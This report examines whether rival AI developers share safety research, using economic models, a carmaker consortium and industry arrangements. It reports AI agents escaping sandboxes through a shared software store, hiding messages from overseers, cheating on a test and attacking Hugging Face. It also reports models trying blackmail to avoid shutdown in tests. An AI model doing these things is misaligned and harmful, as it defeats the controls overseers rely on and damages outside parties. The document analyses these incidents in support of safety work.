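A carmaker that tells a competitor how its radar detects a stopped lorry helps the competitor sell cars. It still has reason to share if it learns something equally useful in return, or if the competitor would soon have found out anyway. Economists have studied this choice mainly through spillovers, the benefits of a firm's research that reach rivals who haven't paid for them.

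### When joint research means more research

A well-known model of spillovers comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms make the same product. They first decide how much research to do and then how much to produce. The price falls as their total output, Q, rises:

price = a − bQ

Research makes each unit cheaper to produce. Firm i's cost per unit is

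unit cost = A − x_i − βx_j

A is the unit cost without research, x_i is the firm's own research and x_j is its rival's. The spillover, β, lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, research by the rival that cuts its own unit cost by €10 also cuts firm i's by €8, free of charge. Research costs γx²/2, so doing twice as much costs four times as much.

If each firm decides alone, it does this much research:

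x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

If the two choose their research jointly, to maximise their combined profit, but still compete in sales, each does this much:

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

With a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, the formulas give these results:

| Spillover β | Research per firm, deciding alone | Research per firm, deciding jointly | Total output, deciding alone | Total output, deciding jointly |
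|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 8.77 | 7.94 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 8.89 | 8.89 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 8.77 | 10.42 |

When spillovers are large, the firms do much more research together than apart, and customers get more of the product at a lower price. But joint decisions reduce both research and output when spillovers are small.

The crossover comes at 0.5 because, in this model, a firm's sales depend twice as strongly on its own unit cost as on its rival's. One unit of research by the rival cuts the firm's own cost by β, which helps the firm by 2β. It also cuts the rival's cost by 1, which makes the rival a stronger competitor and hurts the firm by 1. The net effect is 2β − 1, which is positive when β is above 0.5. A firm that decides alone ignores its research's effect on its rival, while two firms that decide jointly take it into account, so they do more research when it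 helps the other firm and less when it harms it.

On these numbers, deciding jointly raises profits by about 7 per cent whether β is 0.8 or 0.2. The firms gain by learning more when β is 0.8, but by agreeing not to outdo each other when it is 0.2. Companies' eagerness to cooperate is therefore not evidence that the public will benefit.

The model also covers firms that cooperate on both research and output. With β at 0.8, research rises further, to 3.78 per firm, because the firms keep more of the gain. But total output falls to 8.40, which is lower than with no cooperation at all. This supports letting rivals do pre-competitive research together while making them compete in sales.

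D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1990 correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* lists three influences on β. Pre-competitive results are harder to keep private than the details of a particular product. Results also spread more easily between firms that make standardised products. Members of a research agreement learn more from one another than outsiders do, and β reaches 1 if they share everything, for example in a common laboratory.

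A consortium can increase research even when spillovers start small, if joining it raises them. Suppose the spillover β is 0.2 while the firms work apart but rises to 1 once they join a consortium. Each firm then does 4.00 units of research, compared with 2.63 alone. If the members tell the engineers they send to share nothing, β stays near 0.2 and the consortium may reduce research.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their analysis "very partial". In their model, the two firms are identical, research always succeeds and only lowers costs, there is no reward for finishing first, and the product harms no one. Real firms also do shared and private research at the same time. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* allows for this, and finds that in a market of two firms, shared research makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of the total, and that its share rises with spillovers.

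The degree of rivalry matters too. If the two firms sold in separate markets, one firm's lower costs would not harm the other, and each would welcome any spillover, however small. This fits the Japanese evidence, in which consortia did best when members had similar technology and, though this finding is less certain, few markets in common.

### What the carmakers stood to gain

In the model, research leaks to rivals whether or not a firm wants it to. For communication between vehicles, each carmaker needed its competitors to have the specification, because warnings had to pass between cars of different makes. This is a stronger reason to share than any value of β can represent.

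Suppliers spread knowledge between carmakers even when the carmakers don't cooperate. A company that develops a radar or a brake system for one manufacturer will usually want to sell it to others, so the first customer cannot expect to keep the advantage for long. In PROMETHEUS, the Daimler-Benz and Volkswagen teams built their competing vision systems on the same type of processor. When much of the knowledge would spread anyway, carmakers lose less by cooperating and gain more from sharing the cost.

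The carmakers also had time, since a rival that learned something useful at a workshop in 1990 still had years of engineering and testing to do before it could sell anything. Even distance-keeping cruise control took several years to get from the closing demonstration to the showroom. Early results were therefore fairly safe to discuss, while companies kept the work closest to a product, such as Daimler-Benz's Traffonic, to themselves.

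Liability for crashes gave carmakers a reason to share research. A carmaker whose automatic brakes fail may have to compensate the victims, and shared tests and specifications can help it find faults early and show that it took care. But uncertainty about liability also discouraged work on the most ambitious product, the self-driving car.

The European carmakers also had a common rival in Japanese carmakers. According to *Embedding the market during times of crisis*, a history of how European competition policy treated the car industry, Japanese cars had reached an average of 7 per cent of sales in Europe's main car-making countries by 1981, and about 23 per cent in European countries without their own manufacturers. The European companies had formed a committee in 1972 to agree on technical standards for safety and pollution, and it later coordinated their efforts to keep Japanese cars out.

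That history is a reason to be cautious about the carmakers' motives. The same companies were used to working together on keeping prices up as well as on safety, through distribution agreements that limited competition between dealers in different countries. In 1985 the European Commission exempted these agreements from its competition rules for ten years, at the expense of consumers.

No one measured β for any part of PROMETHEUS, so the model is only a loose explanation of how the partners shared research. Still, they shared most where they needed one another and least where they expected to compete.

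### How AI developers' position differs

Frontier developers have no close equivalent of the car-to-car radio. A customer who uses Claude to write software gains nothing if OpenAI's model has the same safety features. The public does gain, because otherwise someone refused help with a biological weapon by one model could turn to the other. Like warnings between cars, a safeguard therefore does the most good when every capable model has it. But much of the benefit goes to outsiders who do not pay for it, as with pedestrian protection in cars.

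Specialist evaluators such as METR, which investigated OpenAI's runaway agents in July 2026, could do some of what suppliers do in the car industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give such evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. An organisation that works inside several companies will learn which safety methods work, even if it must keep the details confidential.

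Developers have far less time than carmakers. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei puts the leading American companies "rarely more than a few months apart". A rival might use a good training method in its next model within weeks or months of hearing about it. Speed also makes careful research harder. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk, but wrote in the announcement of its revised safety policy (2026) that more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

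The fast pace of AI development makes sharing easier in one way, because secrets lose their value quickly. A carmaker might use the same braking software for years, but an AI developer may lose little by explaining how it protected a model it has already replaced.

Liability also gives AI developers a weaker incentive to prevent harm. The worst car crash costs a tiny fraction of what a large carmaker is worth, so the company can pay for the harm and has a reason to prevent it. Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

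In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants to keep existing liability law but thinks it cannot ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is vital but not enough, because "the incentives do not line up".

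Another difference is that much AI safety research improves the product. Alignment research, which tries to make a model behave as intended, often does this, so a company that gives away a good method strengthens a direct competitor. In the spillover model, this leaves the company worse off unless it gets enough in return.

Other safety work gives little commercial advantage. Few customers, for example, will choose a model because it has classifiers, which are programs that check its inputs and outputs and block dangerous material such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Developers will therefore probably be more willing to share classifiers, tests for dangerous abilities and accident reports than new ways of training a model to behave well.

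Safety practices seem to spread easily. Anthropic published its first policy for catastrophic risks in September 2023, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Some companies also introduced classifiers like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had such policies by early 2026. If the spillover model applied here, spillovers this large would mean that each company does too little alone and that they would do more together. But the model assumes that research pays for itself by lowering a company's costs. A safeguard that only protects outsiders doesn't lower those costs, so rivals may neglect it even when they decide jointly.

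### When the first to finish takes the prize

The spillover model has no reward for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes instead that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by taking risks.

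A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same level of safety, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more.

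Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
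| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger. Surprisingly, so does knowing rivals' capabilities, in most cases. If the leading team can see how far ahead it is, it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 or more chooses full safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes its biggest risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win, so those risks seldom lead to disaster.

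The bottom row is an exception. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, teams do better when they know one another's capabilities than when they know only their own.

This result is a problem for joint research, since engineers who meet every month will find out roughly how far their rivals have got. Yet Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing technology and merging projects, because both can build trust and reduce enmity. Their formulas suggest that the drop in enmity can outweigh the added risk. In a race between two teams with µ = 2, moving from private to public knowledge raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent, but halving enmity as well brings it down to 23 per cent.

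Carmakers were never in such a race. Mitsubishi's early lead in lane keeping, for example, did not give it control of the car market. Today's AI business is not a perfect example of such a race either, because several companies sell comparable models and coming second can still be profitable.

The model would fit better if a company could use its lead in AI to build a bigger one. Amodei believes this has begun. He says in his September essay that progress has become drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI can increasingly help build the next generation of AI. If a company's best AI system does much of the research for its successor, a few months' lead could grow instead of disappearing.

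### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used similar reasoning when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the company could not introduce them in time, it would pause development.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. The company said the overall danger depends on all developers. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

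The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was always conditional. An earlier version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent ones. The company used to begin with strict safeguards that it could relax if others did not follow, but it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

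An appendix sets out these conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risks are contained. The leader in the race model does the same when its lead is large. If all its close competitors can make such a case, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay until it can. If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that costs no more to introduce, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

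Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Joint research could help, because rivals that test their safeguards by common methods could see whether each other's protections work. They could exchange that evidence without revealing how capable their next models will be. But the promise to delay when in the lead also depends on knowing competitors' progress, and that kind of knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

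Anthropic gives three reasons for the change besides competition: its tests often could not show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, the American government had been slow to act, and no company could achieve the highest level of security by itself. Williams and Freund add that a company that must pause when its model becomes dangerous has a perverse incentive not to declare the model dangerous.

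Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

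A company that wants to keep up with its competitors has an obvious interest in arguing that it must, but Anthropic is not alone in this belief. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns about slowing down without government involvement. The companies' beliefs about one another matter in a race even if those beliefs are wrong.

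The episode is better evidence about pauses than about shared research. PROMETHEUS never required a carmaker to keep a finished product off the market, and a joint safety programme need not require that of AI developers. A company can lend researchers to a common project and still release its next model on time, so it may find joint research much easier to promise than a pause.

### Why AI developers might cooperate anyway

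In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise, Amodei announced that the company had voluntarily delayed the first main stage of its next model's training, called pretraining, by at least six weeks. It wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved.

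On a simple reading of the race model, a company with rivals close behind should not do this, but the delay may have slowed Anthropic very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. It could delay important milestones by about two to four weeks if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress.

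Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because some buyers may have been reacting to weekend rumours of a major breakthrough in breaking encryption.

Shared reputation is another reason to cooperate. One company's accident could turn the public and governments against the whole industry, as with the nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

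Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. His evidence is his own experience, and Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they want to fit in.

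Even if the effect is strong, it encourages only some kinds of sharing. A company that attracts staff through better safety has a reason to publicise what it does, but less reason to help its rivals catch up. Aviation's safety team ruled out competition over safety, whereas Amodei wants AI companies to compete on it. Developers that follow his strategy may quickly copy one another's visible practices but keep the most useful methods to themselves.

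Regulation could remove part of this conflict. If the law requires every developer to test its models for the same dangers, no company falls behind by testing, and they can all save money by developing the tests together. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In his November essay, Amodei called for federal legislation that would add compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the use of AI to improve AI.

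However, a national law does not bind foreign competitors. Lifland argues that the United States and China would need an agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and America's lead is much too short for that. In the 1980s, fear of Japan gave European carmakers a reason to do research together. Fear of China may also unite American developers, but it gives them a reason to hurry.

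Finally, developers may fear a catastrophe that would harm them whichever company caused it. The race model includes this fear, so it can show what a safety method is worth to the company that gives it away. If a rival wins with safety s, the expected value to the losing team is s(1 − e). When e is 0.5, raising the rival's safety from 0.6 to 0.8 is worth 0.1 to the losing team. When e is 1, it is worth nothing, because the losing team considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

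Sharing safety research should therefore be easiest between companies that could accept each other's success. The main American developers may well be such companies, despite their rivalry. Developers in different countries are less likely to be, since Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. But even a developer that would hate to see a foreign rival win has some reason to share a method that makes the rival's model safer but no more capable, as long as it would hate a disaster more.

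## What do rival AI developers share now?

AI developers exchange safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its work. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, and the Chinese developers are not members.

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum set three conditions for joining. A company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and take part in the Forum's joint work. Only the first is easy to judge from outside. The founders also planned an executive board to lead the Forum and an advisory board to bring in other points of view. The Forum has its own staff and executive director, but its members fund it, so it has little power to make them share more than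 they want to.

The Forum's AI Safety Fund gives grants to independent researchers. The founding companies and several philanthropists started it in October 2023 with more than $10 million. It made its first grants in April 2024, turned to biological risks in 2025 and announced new recipients that December. The starting sum is less than 2 per cent of what PROMETHEUS cost, even before adjusting for inflation, although the carmakers had no common fund.

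Most of the Forum's publications deal with terms and good practice. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update. How to classify tests for biological risk and what level of ability should trigger stricter protection are typical subjects. This work is useful because two companies cannot compare results if they mean different things by a "dangerous" ability. But none of it resembles PRO-ART, the PROMETHEUS sub-project in which teams from several countries worked on the same scientific problems for years.

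### The information-sharing agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples of each. Flaws include jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model answer a question it should refuse. Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it, and a company might share signs that a particular group of hackers is active. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

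So far only the six members receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes they may use it for, all related to safety or security. These include detecting attacks, designing tests, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and doing safety research.

Suppose Anthropic finds that a question split between two languages gets Claude to explain how to grow a dangerous microbe. It sends the example to the other members in confidence. Google's safety team tries it on Gemini, finds that it works there too, and adjusts the classifiers that block such answers. The team may also generate similar examples and train Gemini to refuse them, but it must not use what it learned about Claude to build a better rival product.

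That last rule is hard to enforce because an engineer who has read a detailed report on a competitor's model cannot forget it in the next design meeting. The agreement addresses this mainly by covering only a short list of serious risks. The Forum argues that a short list also brings together the teams that work on those risks and spares everyone else many marginal reports. It has also set up legal and technical systems to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

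The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reported that members had used the agreement to exchange all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the exchanges to develop guidance and test data for requests that might have an innocent or a dangerous purpose, for example in biology. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next. In its May brief, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said they had led to "concrete safety and security improvements".

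Neither document gives any figures. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports the members exchanged, how quickly they sent them, which members contributed, or what changed as a result. A company could in principle read everyone else's reports and send none of its own. The Forum has not published the agreement, so it is unclear whether the other members could do anything about that. American nuclear operators would find it harder to withhold data unnoticed, because they all report the same data to INPO.

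The Forum's claims are still believable, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a company that learns of it from a rival doesn't have to discover it itself. But the Forum is reporting on its own success, and its members have good reason to want a favorable report while governments are deciding whether to regulate them.

The May brief also argues that governments should keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reporting, because companies would tell competitors less about faults if they then had to tell a regulator too. It therefore suggests that near misses and other less serious events should generally go through voluntary channels. Aviation offers some support for this, since pilots report more when they do not fear punishment. This arrangement also suits the Forum's members best, and events at OpenAI soon showed how it can fail.

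### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other access through its normal developer interface, with some outer safeguards switched off so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

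OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time when unsure, and so made few false statements. OpenAI's own models answered more often and were wrong more often.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in long simulated conversations and tasks. It judged o3 to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help a simulated user with dangerous requests, such as planning an attack. Every model tested from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its operator in invented scenarios where doing so would keep it running.

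Both sides published findings from the exercise that embarrassed them, which is better evidence of real cooperation than anything the Forum has released. The exercise also showed that a rival's tests can find problems that a company missed or gave less weight in its own testing.

The testing is weaker as a comparison of the two companies' models. Each company chose the tests it ran and knew its own models far better than the other's, so it might easily have set up the other's models badly. The models were also already on sale, so any fault the testers found had reached customers weeks or months earlier, and neither company had to reveal what it was working on next.

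At the beginning of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep allowing access for safety tests. Rivals can evidently maintain some cooperation on safety during a dispute. The exchange seems to have been a one-off, though, and repeating the tests with every new model would be much more useful.

### How fast did the Hugging Face warning travel?

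When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers had reason to want to know, because their own agents might do the same. OpenAI has published a detailed timeline, so readers can trace how far each warning spread and when.

The agents were working in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no connection to the internet or to one another. But they could fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store. At about that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden connections.

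A second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team rebuilt it, removed some weaknesses, and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what it meant. The agents had a new message board running by 8 July, and on 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

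| Who received a warning from OpenAI | Date in 2026 | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog, the maker of Artifactory | 6 July | 10 days after agents first used the flaw |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 days after agents first ran commands on its servers |
| The public | 21 July | 1 day after OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |
| Readers of the full technical report | 26 August | 37 days after OpenAI made the connection |

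Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found the connection only after another alarm, on 19 July, when its staff came across Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had just replaced.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day. Nearly all the delay came earlier, inside the company. One team had seen the warning signs more than six weeks before the attack, but the people who could have acted on them had not. Even under an agreement to share warnings, companies cannot pass on a warning that its first recipients do not recognise. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should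 have led to an earlier response, and says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's account mentions contact with Hugging Face and JFrog but no separate warning to competing developers. OpenAI may have warned them in confidence through the Forum, whose exchanges are secret. Otherwise, they found out from the public announcement.

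OpenAI would have lost very little by warning other developers earlier. At the end of May, it could have told them that agents were leaving notes for one another in a software store and using the store to get online, and advised them to check theirs. The warning would have revealed nothing about how OpenAI trains its models, and it would have fitted the March 2025 agreement, which covers models' ability to act without human direction. But the agreement is voluntary, and at that stage the notes looked like a curiosity. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would probably not have helped either, since nobody had yet classed this as one.

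Rivals had to wait another five weeks to learn the scale of the attack. People had at first believed that one or two agents were responsible, but the investigators found that about 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents shared what they knew much faster than the companies did. Within four hours, the agents had developed a method of cheating on every task in the test, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

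The report by METR and Redwood Research supports OpenAI's account of the attack but covers the missed warnings in much less detail, because it dealt mostly with the week of 7 to 13 July. The evidence on May and June comes from OpenAI alone. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that to investigate such incidents properly, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

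### What carmakers pool in PARTS

Carmakers in the United States have a more systematic way of learning from failures. Since 2018 a group of them has worked with the federal road safety agency in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which studies how well driver assistance works in real crashes. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the partnership and holds the data.

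Each carmaker tells MITRE which safety equipment it fitted to each car. State governments supply police crash records. MITRE matches the two by vehicle identification number and publishes results for all makes together. The companies do not see one another's data, and the published results do not rank brands.

The first study, in 2022, covered 47 million cars from eight manufacturers and 12 million crashes in 13 states. To find out whether automatic braking works, the analysts compared crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead, which the system should prevent, with crashes in which the car was hit from behind. A car's own brakes cannot prevent the second kind, so the analysts used it to measure how much the car was exposed to traffic. They estimated that automatic braking prevented 49 per cent of crashes into the vehicle ahead. For example, if cars without the system hit another vehicle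 100 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, cars with it would do so 51 times.

Lane-keeping systems did far less, reducing the number of cars that ran off the road by about 8 per cent. The first study did not establish an effect for braking systems designed to detect pedestrians. A larger study in 2025 found that they reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by 9 per cent. It also found that automatic braking had improved, preventing 46 per cent of rear-end crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

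A single carmaker would have struggled to get these results. In a simple count, random error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so 100 crashes give an error of about 10 per cent and 10,000 give about 1 per cent. Companies can detect small effects, such as those of lane keeping and pedestrian detection, only by combining their data.

AI developers have suitable numbers to combine. After the break-in, OpenAI searched millions of its models' training and test runs for misbehaviour and found that attempts to probe the computer system and to communicate without permission became more common as one training run went on. If every developer counted such attempts in the same way and sent the totals to a neutral body, they could see whether this increase is a general tendency or specific to OpenAI's methods, without showing competitors their transcripts.

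But the police record car crashes, so a carmaker cannot improve its results by leaving some out. AI developers cannot easily copy this advantage, because the records of what AI agents do are mostly in the hands of the company that runs them. Hugging Face happened to notice a break-in, but when agents misbehave without harming an outsider, only their developer knows. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and compulsory incident reporting among the gaps in regulation.

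### Which information can rivals safely exchange?

The table lists the main kinds of safety information, roughly from easiest to hardest for rivals to exchange. The order is a judgement, and particular cases may well differ.

| Information | What a rival gains | What could go wrong | How developers share it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | A reason to check its own systems for the same fault | Bad publicity, lawsuits or an investigation | Public reports of serious incidents |
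| Flaws, such as jailbreaks | Time to block an attack | A leak would help attackers | Frontier Model Forum |
| Test methods | Results that it can compare with others' | Models may find or learn the answers | Publications, the Forum and the 2025 exchange |
| Training methods | A safer model, and often a more useful one | The company gives away a commercial advantage | Publication, when a company chooses |
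| Unreleased models | Early warning of new dangers | Theft, or disclosure of abilities and plans | Hardly at all |

Incidents come first because an account of what went wrong rarely helps a competitor build a better product. The obstacles to sharing them are embarrassment and legal risk, which a confidentiality agreement can reduce.

Flaws are riskier to share, mainly because of misuse rather than competition. A list of working jailbreaks would help anyone who wants to misuse a model, and the danger of a leak grows with the number of people who can read it. This is a good reason for the Forum to start with six companies and to be cautious about its plan to admit others.

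Sharing test methods can help models cheat, as the Hugging Face case shows. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Once they got online, they read the test's published paper and program and worked out how to get the code without doing the task. The paper also led them to believe that the examiner would check their method, so many agents that already had the right answer kept attacking Hugging Face, even though OpenAI's version had no such check. Rivals can share a test's design widely, but they need to keep the answers and the scoring program where no model can reach them.

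Pooling results might have helped here. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI could not be sure whether the unsolved tasks were impossible or just very hard. If the other developers' models had failed on the same tasks, that would have strongly suggested that some were faulty, and the companies could have repaired or removed those.

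Cooperation on safety conflicts with competition most directly over training methods, and unreleased models are even harder to share. A rival that tested one would learn what its developer could do and roughly when, and in the race model that knowledge usually increases the danger. Companies may therefore be least willing to share the models that most need outside testing. An unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face, and a repeat of the 2025 exchange would not have included it, because that exchange covered only public models.

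Some safety research stays private for good reasons. A detailed method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon, for example, may help someone make one. The Forum says it wants to distribute tools and resources that are too sensitive to publish. Sharing them privately is better than not sharing them, but the results then go to the companies with the least independence and not to university researchers, who might find mistakes in them.

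Outsiders cannot tell how much research developers withhold for commercial reasons, because they cannot see what goes unpublished. A document is easier to judge when readers are told what was left out. METR (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report says so. Readers of that report therefore know roughly where material is missing, while readers of the Forum's updates do not know whether anything was left out.

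### A standards body and a White House accord

In the second half of 2026, developers also began to plan common rules. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American body to test the most powerful models before release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, the body could also slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis thought the industry should provide most of the money, because the work would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power.

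On 15 September, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three were planning a self-regulatory body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, there was no public sign of a launch.

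The Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) describes plans for SAFA to support tests by outside organisations before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and decide how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. It also reports that the planners disagreed on whether SAFA should test models itself, since a centre in the American commerce department already does some of this. They were considering several people for the senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser. They had not yet contacted everyone on their list.

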